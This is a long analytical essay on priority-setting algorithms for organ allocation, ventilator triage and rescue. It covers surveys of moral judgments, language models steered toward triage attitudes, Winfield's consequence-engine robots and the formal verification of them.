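Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need. Nearly every patient is predicted to live for about four and a half of the five years after a transplant, so the post-transplant half of the calculation hardly distinguishes between patients. The narrow range of urgency figures in the flood had the same effect. As a result, a scheme intended to maximise life-years came close to putting the sickest first.

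A longer time limit would help younger patients, but perhaps by less than the invented case suggests. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* followed patients for longer and compared those who had transplants with those who did not. The gain was 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for 50 to 69 and 3.7 for 70 or more. The large advantage for older patients disappears, even though the method still stops counting at a set time and so understates the gain for the youngest. The patients who went without a transplant may also have differed in other ways.

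### The official response

A patient group had warned about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The issue reached the public in 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had discovered by accident that an algorithm would decide her place. Her doctors could not override it and she could not appeal. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives.

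Its own figures support that reply only for the early years. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and survival after transplant did not worsen. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%.

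The service also held a formal review. Seven patient organisations responded jointly in *NLOS Review* (2025), from PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile-duct disease. They asked the service to publish the calculation for peer review, reconsider how age counts, look beyond five years now that more data exist, and include quality of life. PSC Support agreed that the scheme had to change. The service scheduled a presentation of its draft recommendations for September 2025.

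Change has been slow. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025, lists revisions to how many livers a centre may accept at a time and to the criteria for splitting a liver. Neither affects the score. Late that year, the service's statisticians were still helping to evaluate changes arising from the review, so the five-year limit was probably still in force at the start of 2026.

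### Ventilators: steps instead of weights

Savulescu and Dominic Wilkinson avoided weights in a different way when they wrote an algorithm for allocating ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic. It applies principles one after another:

1. Give priority to patients whose chance of survival a ventilator would raise the most and who would need it for the shortest time. This step is mandatory.
2. If there are still too few ventilators, apply a further principle. The options include maximising QALYs, drawing lots, and considering age, responsibility, social value or historical injustice.

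The first step has two parts, but both serve the goal of saving the most people, so designers can combine them with arithmetic. Suppose one patient has an 80% chance of survival and needs a ventilator for six weeks, while others have a 40% chance and need one for two weeks each. All would die without it. Over six weeks, one ventilator could save an expected 0.8 lives if it went to the first patient, or 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 if it went to three of the others in turn. Designers don't have to decide how much a week matters compared with a percentage point, because they need such weights only when the criteria serve different goals.

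In the flood, any trip uses up the boat's only chance, so the first step picks House B for its 1.20 extra lives and the second step never applies. The weakness of a strict order is that a patient with a 51% chance comes before one with a 49% chance, however much the second step would favour the other. In a public survey by Savulescu and his colleagues, far more people wanted to toss a coin when the chances were that close. The designer could treat similar chances as tied, but would then face the problems with tolerances and bands that arose with leximin.

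Savulescu's method for choosing and ordering the steps is "collective reflective equilibrium". It extends an idea of Rawls's, in which a person adjusts principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. The collective version starts with surveys, interviews or citizens' juries to find out what the public thinks about a range of cases. Ethicists then apply several moral theories to the same cases. Where theory and public opinion disagree, the ethicists revise one or the other, then turn the most coherent result into a policy. Savulescu concedes that it is not clear how to decide which to revise.

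The surveys also found that people preferred to save the able-bodied over the disabled. Savulescu thinks there is a strong argument for giving blind, deaf and paralysed people equal consideration, since they report being as happy as others once they have adapted. He would therefore override the public's preference, at least for those disabilities, but follow its preference for saving the greater number.

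He defends saving the greater number by pointing out that utilitarianism, the veil of ignorance and public opinion all support it. But if Harsanyi was right, self-interest behind the veil leads to the utilitarian answer anyway, so the first two are not independent support and the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Harris objects that such policies should be based on moral theory alone, not on public preferences. Savulescu answers that philosophers do not agree on a theory, so theory alone cannot produce a policy either. That seems right, but the ventilator algorithm does not yet follow his alternative, because he says that he and his colleagues surveyed opinion extensively but did not try to make it cohere with the theories. They made saving the most people mandatory because it was the strongest relevant preference in the Moral Machine data and seemed the least controversial.

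### Double counting

In the flood score, a person's chance of survival without the boat counts towards both urgency and life-years gained. If the river rose at House B and cut each resident's chance from 0.30 to 0.10, the house would gain 0.20 in urgency and 6 life-years. A designer might want this double counting as a rough way of giving priority to people in danger, but it is a mistake to do it without noticing and then treat the two weights as separate.

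The ventilator algorithm would do the same if its second step maximised QALYs, which already include the chance of survival. British doctors came close to this when they used "frailty". They feared that age limits for ventilators would be unlawful, and Savulescu says that frailty, which the law did not protect, stood in for the chance, length and quality of survival at once. A score with separate entries for frailty and survival would penalise the same patients more than once.

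In the lung data, one group falling behind on several criteria at once is a sign that the criteria overlap. Two transplant directors in Florida, Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, argued in a comment to HRSA that older patients with scarred lungs already lose points for shorter predicted survival, and that the new weight on distance will hurt them again because they often depend on lungs from far away. Transplant rates for patients aged 65 and over levelled off between 2022 and 2024, while rates for other ages generally kept rising. This happened before the distance weight changed, so it can support only their claim about predicted survival. A designer can test for overlap by removing one criterion at a time and checking whose ranking changes.

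### Cut-offs

The lung score removed the 250-mile circle but kept a sharper boundary at age 18. A 17-year-old candidate gets 18.9 points that an 18-year-old does not. In 2024, when the bonus was 20 points, about two-thirds of adult recipients had total scores below 36, so the bonus equaled more than half the total score of most adult recipients. Adults under 35 had the lowest transplant rate among adult age groups that year. They may have been less ill, so a fair test of the boundary's effect would compare equally ill patients just above and below 18.

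The problem is clearer with height. Short people need small lungs, and the score gives them extra points, which rise steeply for the very short. Since 2023, candidates under 150 centimetres have had a higher transplant rate than those between 150 and 160 centimetres. In 2024, the 150–160 group had the highest death rate of any height group, at 19.1 per 100 patient-years. In the annual report, Valapour and colleagues suggest that this group has similar trouble to the shorter candidates in finding lungs that fit but does not get similar priority.

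### Missing groups

A score can also fail people whom its designers modelled badly. In the first three years of the liver scheme, patients with cancer rarely received offers through the score. The scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, built from different data. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) pointed out that adding cancer to a patient's record, with everything else the same, raised the patient's predicted survival without a transplant and so lowered the score. Narayanan and colleagues note that this appeared only when someone ran invented patients through both models. The service updated the models in October 2022.

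Simulations can wrongly predict how a score will affect a group of patients. The 2022 lung study predicted that people with blood type O, who can accept lungs only from type O donors, would rise from 46% of recipients to 51%. After the new score began, their share fell from 46.6% to 42.5%. The score had stopped giving priority to patients whose blood type matched the donor's exactly, so more type O lungs went to patients with other blood types. The network increased the points for type O patients in September 2023, and their transplant rate recovered somewhat. The 2026 weights reduced those points from 5 to 4.7.

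Other liver patients have a need that the score does not measure. They are unlikely to die soon but suffer badly, for example from an itch so severe that they cannot sleep. The UK scheme puts many of them on a separate list and gives each liver a random 10% chance of going to that list first. Of 4,910 livers, 491 went to it first. Reserving a share of livers avoids having to decide how much itching equals a year of life, but someone still has to choose the percentage, and patients on the list can wait for years.

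The last problem is that the two-year results did not separately count people waiting for a second transplant, who make up 3.6% of the list. When a patient representative asked why at a lung committee meeting in May 2025, the presenter said that the three-year report might include them, since by then there could be enough cases to analyse (OPTN, 2025). The report did have a separate row for patients with diseases of the lung's blood vessels, so the committee could see that they were more likely than others to die or become too ill for a transplant while waiting, even after reviewers had granted them extra points.

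## Learning the priorities from people or from language models

The lung network set some of its weights by asking people in transplantation to compare the criteria. A designer can also ask about particular cases, by showing people pairs of patients and asking whom they would save. The designer then fits a score to each patient or a weight to each feature, and applies the results to cases that nobody has judged.

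The Bradley–Terry model is a common way to fit the scores. It treats each choice as a contest between two people with scores vᵢ and vⱼ. The probability that a respondent chooses person i is:

P(i over j) = vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ)

Suppose 100 people say whom the flood boat should save if rescue were equally likely to succeed for everyone. Eighty choose the girl over one of the 70-year-olds, and 65 choose her over the ill man. If her score is set to 1, each 70-year-old's is 20/80 = 0.25 and the ill man's is 35/65 = 0.54. The model predicts that 68% of people would choose the ill man over a 70-year-old, although nobody compared those two. Multiplying each person's gain in survival by their score gives 0.50 for House A, 0.30 for House B and 0.26 for House C, so the boat goes to the girl.

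A designer could easily misread these scores, because they measure how many people prefer the girl, not how strongly. If only 60 people had chosen her over a 70-year-old, each 70-year-old would score 0.67 and House B would win with 0.80. The winning house changes at about 71 people. Yet 95 people might all think her claim only slightly better, while a group of 60 might include many who think it far better. If all 100 chose her, the formula would make her claim infinitely greater.

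### Kidney exchange

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried the method on kidney exchange, in which patients with a willing but incompatible donor trade donors. Most of the team worked at Duke University and the University of Maryland. Exchanges already use algorithms because finding the largest possible set of trades is too complex to do by hand. Several sets can be equally large but help different patients, and the team wanted a principled way to choose between them.

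They first asked 100 online workers to name four features of a patient that ought to count and four that ought not to. Among the features that ought to count, 80 answers concerned age, 53 concerned health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use, and 44 concerned other health problems. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its total. The team then invented eight patients who differed in those three respects, and 289 other workers judged all 28 pairs.

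| Patient | Score fitted separately | Score fitted from the three features |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, drinks rarely, otherwise healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Aged 30, drinks rarely, has had skin cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| Aged 30, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| Aged 70, drinks rarely, otherwise healthy | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| Aged 30, drinks heavily, has had skin cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
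| Aged 70, drinks rarely, has had skin cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| Aged 70, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Aged 70, drinks heavily, has had skin cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

(The paper seems to print six of the figures in the last column against the wrong patients. The model multiplies the penalties for separate features, and the printed order does not fit that pattern. The order shown here does, and it also agrees with the respondents' choices, which penalised heavy drinking more than past skin cancer.)

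Being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.09, five drinks a day before diagnosis by 0.13, and skin cancer in remission by 0.29. These penalties fall in the same order in which the first group named the features, but their sizes depend heavily on the example chosen for each feature. If the researchers had chosen an active cancer, or two drinks a day, the order might have changed.

Freedman and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare groups of different sizes, so their algorithm first maximizes the number of transplants and uses the scores only to break ties.

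In simulations of five years of matching, the standard algorithm found a match for about 62% of patients of every type. Adding the scores left the total unchanged, but the algorithm then matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest. Nearly all of the change was in pairs in which the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB, which are the hardest to match. The team also tried almost equal scores in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, because a score four times as high does not make a patient four times as important to save. The matches hardly changed, because the order of the scores matters far more than their size when they are used only to break ties.

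This is a sensible use of survey data, but it would not help the flood boat choose. Going to House B would save more lives than any other choice, so an engine built like this would go there without using the scores. If the designer instead multiplied gains in survival by the scores, the scores' exact sizes would matter, and those are the least reliable part of the result.

The team did not want exchanges to adopt its weights. It said a real scheme would need to involve patients, donors and doctors, and give expert advice to the people making the judgments, for example on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. In The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?*, John Dickerson, a computer scientist on the team, said he doubted any of them favoured leaving organ allocation entirely to crowds.

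### Correcting the answers before using them

People who wrongly think a past skin cancer makes a transplant pointless will give that history too much weight. To correct for such errors, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose estimating what people would say if they were informed, rational and impartial. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher at Duke, also worked on the kidney study.

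They begin with a transplant surgeon who is woken by the hospital at 3 a.m. and has a few minutes to choose which patient gets a kidney. He is groggy, has no time to read the charts and presumably likes some patients more than others. They imagine a program that has learned from hundreds of his own judgments and predicts what he would say without those handicaps. If the program disagrees with him, he has a reason to stop and think, but he still makes the decision.

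The model for correcting people's answers is an argument by the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who thought the public would reject the death penalty if it knew more about it. To correct for ignorance, researchers would give groups different amounts of information and measure how much their answers change. To detect confusion, they would compare answers about patients who differ in three, six or nine features. To reduce bias, they would withhold features such as race, then check whether the program still favours white patients over otherwise similar black ones.

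Suppose 80% of people choose a light drinker over a heavy drinker, but only 60% do after learning that both would live equally long with the kidney. The heavy drinker's score rises from 0.25 to 0.67. A designer should use the second score if the survey was meant to measure concern about survival. The remaining gap may come from people who blame heavy drinkers for their illness, and more medical facts will not change their minds.

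Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that they have not tested all of these corrections and that confusion can be hard to tell from a reasonable response to context. Having five children may count in a patient's favour, for example, but not if the patient has abused them. A formula that gives having children a fixed weight would credit both patients equally, while a more flexible program would need many more answers to learn the exception.

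The researchers must also decide which facts to supply. They could tell respondents about the survival of heavy drinkers, the causes of alcoholism, or the patients who die waiting, and each might move the answers in a different direction. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count a change in the answers as an improvement only if the respondents regard the new information as relevant. This partly guards against manipulation, but researchers could still leave out relevant facts that support the opposite answer.

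### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to collect such judgments concerned driverless cars. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website, opened in June 2016, that showed a car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups, each of one to five characters, the car should spare. The dilemmas varied nine features at once, including the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, and users in 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million decisions.

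For each feature, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often users spared characters with it than characters without it, averaging over the other features. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and young people over old. The gap for age was 49 percentage points, so users spared the young about three times out of four. This rate is just above the 71% at which the flood boat switches to the girl.

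The strength of the preferences varied between countries. The researchers sorted 130 countries by their answers and found three broad groups.

| Group | Examples | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | Subgroups of Scandinavian and English-speaking countries |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
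| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

Users in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives, and users in countries with greater economic inequality had a stronger preference for saving people of high status. An engine fitted to local answers might therefore send the same boat to the girl in one country and to the 70-year-olds in another.

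Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive. The users chose to visit the site, so they do not represent their countries, and every outcome was certain, unlike in a real crash or flood. The site also gave users no way to treat the two groups equally. This seems to matter, because Matros and colleagues later found robust support for a rule of equal chances when they offered one. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's kidney survey includes the option of flipping a coin, which helps researchers identify differences that people consider too small to matter.

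### Saving the innocent or saving more

*Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) begins with the river rescue in *I, Robot* and then describes a rescue in which somebody is to blame. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into the sea. A lifeguard, who is a human in some versions and a robot in others, has time to save either the pair or the fisherman.

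Earlier experiments with trolley problems had suggested that people expect robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person for several. But those experiments compared acting with doing nothing, so people may simply have disliked robots that did nothing. The lifeguard, by contrast, saves somebody either way. Sundvall and colleagues ran seven experiments with 3,752 people in total and a web survey that drew about 19,000.

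In the first experiment, people rated a robot that saved the fisherman about one point higher on a seven-point approval scale than one that saved the drunk pair. For a human lifeguard, the difference was only 0.3 points, which could easily have been chance. In later experiments, the robot's described appearance and intelligence both made some difference. The motorboater's wealth had a small effect, far smaller than the effect of being at fault.

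The web survey, run with Finland's public broadcaster, asked only about robots. It included a version in which the motor had failed and nobody was to blame. These are the average ratings, where 7 means "very acceptable".

| Cause of the crash | Robot saves the fisherman | Robot saves the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk motorboaters | 6.32 | 2.94 |
| Motor failure | 4.93 | 5.10 |

When no one is to blame, the order reverses by a small margin. In a more careful experiment with 915 people, the victims were either all drunk and to blame or all sober and innocent. In both cases, people clearly preferred the lifeguard to save the pair. They also rated a robot about half a point lower than a human for saving the fisherman, but rated the robot and the human about the same for saving the pair.

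In the scenarios of two other experiments, one in English and one in Czech, either the fisherman or the pair was drunk. The worst ratings went to a robot that saved a drunk fisherman and left two sober people to die, which violates both standards. Across the studies, people seem to hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever standard is most prominent. Blame mattered more than numbers for both human and robot lifeguards. It seemed to matter even more for robots, but that result disappeared under a different statistical model.

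The near tie in the web survey is hard to reconcile with the strong preference for saving more lives among the Moral Machine's participants. The format may explain part of the difference, because the Moral Machine made people choose, while the survey let them rate each rescue separately. Someone who would always save the pair could still rate saving the fisherman as acceptable. A designer who fitted weights to these ratings might therefore conclude that people care less about the number of lives saved than they do.

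The results on blame are harder for a rescue service to use. If the two people in House B had ignored an order to leave, an engine fitted to these judgments would probably give them less weight and might leave them behind. Leben's test would exclude their refusal, because it does not affect their chance of survival now. That seems the better policy, because a boat crew seldom knows whose fault an emergency is, and letting someone drown is a far heavier penalty than a court would impose for drinking or stubbornness. However, the respondents were told who was at fault, so their answers do not rest on an obvious factual mistake.

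### Giving a language model an attitude

Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, including moral argument, so a designer could ask a model to choose instead of surveying people. The US military has funded research on this for battlefield triage. DARPA (2022) announced a programme called In the Moment for difficult decisions with no agreed right answer. Since researchers cannot score a system against correct answers, they measure how closely its choices match those of a trusted person. Turek (2024), the programme's manager, says it focuses on one kind of trust, a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision.

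Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled them with six attitudes, including fairness, utilitarianism and "moral desert", the view that people who behave well deserve priority. The researchers steer a model by describing an attitude in its instructions. In an example from *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), a car has injured a thief and, less seriously, a person who tried to stop him. Without special instructions, the model chooses to treat the thief first. When instructed to give great weight to moral desert, it chooses the other person and cites their "moral merit".

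Ravichandran and colleagues tested four models on these attitudes. With no target, the models made the choice that fitted the attitude about half the time, as expected if a model gives the same answer whether the target is high or low fairness. With instructions, their average scores rose to between 66% and 75%. Kaleido, a model that rates how relevant a value is and whether it counts for or against an option, reached 81% to 83%. The four language models all date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models could do. But they show that even fairly simple models can change whom they treat according to a short description.

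In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied whether people trust a program more when it shares their attitudes. They tested 64 military medical staff on four attitudes: how much a patient's responsibility for the situation affects the priority they give, how far they favour their own unit, how much they protect themselves, and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have. The participants then judged decisions by programs whose attitudes were more or less similar to their own.

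Similarity predicted trust only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in ratings. When participants had to delegate to one of two programs, they chose the one matched to them over an unmatched one 85% of the time. This is good evidence that people prefer to delegate to a program that agrees with them, but poor evidence that the program chooses well. A medic who treats members of his own unit first may trust a program that does the same, even though it makes a stranger with worse injuries wait and the stranger has no say in the choice.

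*Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, describes a design closer to an ethics engine. The language model scores each option on the chosen attitudes, and a separate statistical step combines the scores and selects an option. Similarly, a flood engine could use a model to estimate how well each destination meets several criteria and an explicit rule to choose between the destinations. The programme's second phase has moved from triage to cybersecurity.

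### Inferring the priorities a model already has

A model with no instructions about priorities still has to favour one result over another. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, measured this in a simpler case, the decision to send a patient to an emergency department. A model can make two mistakes, missing an emergency or sending someone who does not need to go. If a missed emergency costs M and a needless referral costs N, the model should refer the patient whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds:

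N / (N + M)

The threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, if a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, and 10/11, or about 91%, if the reverse is true.

The researchers tested six models at three levels of reasoning effort, or 18 versions in all. They asked each version for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation, then found the cost ratio that best explained its recommendations across 1,248 written cases. All the ratios favoured catching emergencies, but they varied widely between models and between settings of the same model.

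They also told the models which ratio to use. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on generally followed the instruction closely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted toward the requested ratio but not far enough, especially for extreme ratios such as 100 to 1. GPT-5-mini at its lowest reasoning setting and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched off hardly shifted. A rescue service that wrote its priorities into the instructions would therefore need to measure how closely the model followed them.

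The study followed a finding by other researchers that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of clear emergencies. The model that reportedly ran it, GPT-5-mini, was good at ranking patients by danger. Telling the model to count a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the problem came from the service's priorities, and less of it from a lack of medical knowledge. They could not test the service itself. Its priorities also do not explain the whole gap, because it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates should have allowed at the same rate of false alarms.

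Each ratio also depends on the model's probability estimates, which were inaccurate for most of the models. A model that estimates 5% when the true figure is 30% may appear very cautious and still miss many emergencies. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold using a sample of cases that local doctors have reviewed, which can compensate for a consistent error.

This kind of triage weighs two mistakes about one patient, but a designer could adapt the method to trade-offs between people. Suppose a model accepts the flood table's survival figures and sends the boat to the girl in House A, where the gain is 0.50 lives, instead of to House B, where it is 1.20. If the model's choices fit a weighted sum, her survival carries at least 2.4 times the weight of a 70-year-old's. The designer could lower her gain step by step until the model sent the boat to House B. If that happened at 0.30,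 the ratio would be 4. Repeating the test with a boy, a foreign name or a wheelchair would show whether any of these changed the ratio.

### How a language model compares with an explicit engine

A language model can handle facts that nobody anticipated. If the crew reports that someone in House B is a doctor, or that a neighbour in House C has a canoe, the model can take this into account at once. An explicit engine cannot use anything that has no place in its payoff table or rules. The language model's flexibility is also a risk, because a designer who wants to exclude occupation must keep it out of the model's input or stop the model from acting on it.

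The explicit engine is more stable than a language model because it gives the same result whenever it receives the same figures, unless it has to draw lots. Ravichandran and colleagues made their models repeatable by fixing the random settings, but that only guarantees the same answer to exactly the same words. A dispatcher might describe the same flood by who would live or by who would die, or might list House C first. A tester should try many such descriptions and count how often the model sends the boat to a different house.

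Yamin and colleagues got similar results when they expressed the same priorities as a ratio of costs and as a probability threshold. But changing the reasoning setting altered the models' default priorities even when the wording stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that people also judge the same act differently on different days and when it is worded differently. Freedman and colleagues reversed the order of the patients on the screen for half of their respondents to cancel out any effect of position.

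Explicit engines and language models also differ in how far anyone can trust the reasons offered for their choices. In an explicit engine, the rule that selects the row is the reason for the choice, though it may not be the rule the designer intended, as the errors in Leben's printed code show. A language model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice. In the case of the thief, a tester could remove the theft and keep the injuries the same. If the model still treated the other person first, moral merit was probably not the reason. In Kitware's design, anyone can check how the scores led to the recommendation, but the explanation for each score needs the same test.

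People's own explanations can be wrong in the same way. One benefit Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expect from their method is that it can be used to compare the features people say should matter with the ones that actually affect their choices.

### Copied prejudices and public support

The Moral Machine data support Leben's objection that a program that learns from people will copy their prejudices. Users preferred to spare athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, and designers should not want a rescue boat to follow those preferences.

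The usual reply is that people should choose the relevant features first and let the program learn only their weights. Freedman and colleagues did this, and most of their respondents thought race an unacceptable criterion. But a permitted feature, such as lung damage, can act as a proxy for a forbidden one, such as poverty. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues suggest checking for such effects and then revising the principle, the weights or both. This could apply, for example, to a kidney algorithm that favours patients in good general health.

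A vote on the features can also reintroduce prejudice. In the kidney survey, those who mentioned a patient's contribution to society favored counting it by seven to three, and those who mentioned criminal record favored counting it by nine to four. The researchers left both out because few people had mentioned them, but a larger or differently worded survey might have included them. In a society that approved of slavery, most respondents might have said that whether a person was enslaved should count. Correcting their factual errors might have changed some minds, but probably not all.

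Leben would instead argue for a moral theory and program it into the machine, but other people have to live with the result. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue for consulting the public because its concerns may be valid even when experts do not share them, because it pays for public hospitals, and because it may stop supporting a hospital that ignores its values. Awad and colleagues argue in the Moral Machine paper that even if ethicists agreed on a rule for driverless cars, their work would be useless if people refused to use the cars.

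That argument is weaker for a flood boat, because someone stranded on a roof cannot wait for a boat with a different rule. But the argument from public funding applies fully, and Leben's rule would be hard to defend to the public that pays for the boat. People might accept priority for whoever stands to lose most, but few would accept letting a hundred sick people die to save one healthy person. A rule's popularity doesn't make it right, however, as the preference for executives shows.

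A designer can give the public more say on some questions than on others. Arguments about fairness seem a better basis than a survey for excluding race, social status and blame. A survey could help with questions that those arguments don't settle, such as how steeply priority should rise for people who are worse off. Respondents could judge rescues in which only the numbers of people and their chances of survival vary, so that blame and status could not affect the results.

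## Running the engine in a robot and checking what it does

So far the engine has chosen once, from a finished payoff table. A robot has to fill in the table itself and choose again as people move, which can go wrong even with a very simple rule. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tried this with small wheeled robots.

One robot, A, had to cross an arena without entering a square "hole" that existed only in software. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. H avoided obstacles but could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. A could save H only by getting in its way, so that H swerved.

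Winfield and colleagues call A's program a consequence engine. It repeats this loop every half second:

1. Read the position and heading of each robot.
2. For each of about 30 points that A could drive to, simulate the next ten seconds for every robot.
3. Score the danger to each robot from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. If H is equally safe whatever A does, allow any move that is safe for A. Otherwise, allow only the moves that leave H least unsafe.
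5. Pass the result to A's controller, which picks a move.

They illustrate the scoring with four moves.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls |

The rule selects "ahead right", although two other moves are safer for the robot. Winfield later points out in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025) that this move also has the lowest combined danger, with a total of 8 compared with 10 or 20 for the others. But choosing the lowest total would be a different rule. If the collision would wreck the robot, the robot's score would rise to 10 and the move's total to 14, so a robot choosing the lowest total would stand still and let the human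 fall.

With one H in the arena, A intercepted it in every run and then continued to its goal. The conditions were much easier than those the triage robots faced. A motion-tracking system supplied the positions of A and each H, the program already contained a map, and a laptop ran the simulations.

### Two people in danger

In the next trial, a second stand-in, H2, also drove towards the hole from the same distance. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) reports that A saved one of them in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

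A clearly had time to save one robot. In the failed runs it started towards one, detected the danger to the other almost at once and turned round, and it kept switching until it was too late to reach either. In slides from the following year, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) explain that the program was "in effect, memoryless". Each loop started with no record of the previous choice, so when the two dangers were nearly equal, a tiny change in position could reverse the decision. Chance also explains many of the successes. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so A sometimes detected one danger early enough to deal with it before the other appeared.

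Altogether A saved 22 of the 66 stand-ins. If it had picked one at random and stuck with that choice, it would probably have saved at least 33, since it never failed when it had only one to rescue.

| Fix | Why the switching stops | What it costs when the facts change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first choice | Later loops cannot overrule it | The robot carries on even if its target is already safe |
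| Add a cost for switching | A new target must be better by a set margin | The robot ignores any improvement smaller than the margin |
| Break ties by a rule, such as nearest first | Every loop gives the same answer to the same tie | A new reading can end the tie and turn the robot round |

Winfield and colleagues call the first fix "just as bad" as indecision. That seems too harsh for their experiment, where the fix would have saved more robots, but it is a fair concern in the flood. A boat programmed never to change its choice would keep heading for House B even after a neighbour with a canoe had rescued everyone there.

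Requiring a minimum gain before the boat switches handles this better, if the minimum is sensible. Suppose the boat follows the most-lives rule but turns round only to gain at least 0.2 expected lives. If one of the two people in House B leaves by canoe, going there would still save 0.60 expected lives, against 0.50 at House A, so the boat keeps going. If both leave, it turns towards the girl in House A. With a minimum of 0.6, it would carry on to the empty house, because turning round would gain only 0.50. Each refusal to switch loses fewer expected lives than the minimum, so a designer can at least state a limit on the loss each time.

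Leximin breaks any remaining ties by drawing lots. An engine that redraws them every half second will keep switching between people, so it has to draw once and store the result. One reader of Winfield's blog noted that Isaac Asimov had used this fix in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to it. With "nearest first", the engine has less need to store its choice, because each move towards someone makes that person nearer still.

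Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing whom to save, because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason for engineers not to decide whether a child comes before an adult, but a weaker one for having no rule at all, since hardly any moral theory prefers losing both people to saving one of them.

Winfield's group later used humanoid robots to repeat the first experiments, and in his 2025 account he explained the dithering the same way. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other group that had put moral principles into real robots. In July 2025, Winfield wrote that no ethical robots were in real-world use yet and that there probably would be none for some years.

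### What a proof covers

Thirty-three runs can reveal a fault but cannot rule out others. Formal verification is meant to rule them out. In model checking, one form of formal verification, a program checks every possible execution of another program against a property written in logic.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the consequence engine so that they could check it this way. They also had to reduce its environment to a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one move, and two humans each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

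They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. So they proved a conditional property for each human:

always [(robot believes H is in danger) and (robot believes it has a safe path to H) → robot never believes H has fallen]

They also calculated probabilities for the same model and found that the second human fell into the hole 71.9% of the time. The robot's first move took it to a far corner, and whenever both humans were in danger at once, the hole blocked its way to the second. This is consistent with the first result because the property doesn't cover people the robot cannot reach, even if its own earlier move put them out of reach. The property also concerns only what the robot believes, so a robot whose sensors missed the fall would still satisfy it.

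Dennis and colleagues then checked the engine without any grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a human falls, the robot falls, a human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 in all. They proved that the engine selects an action in which a human falls only if a human falls under every other action too.

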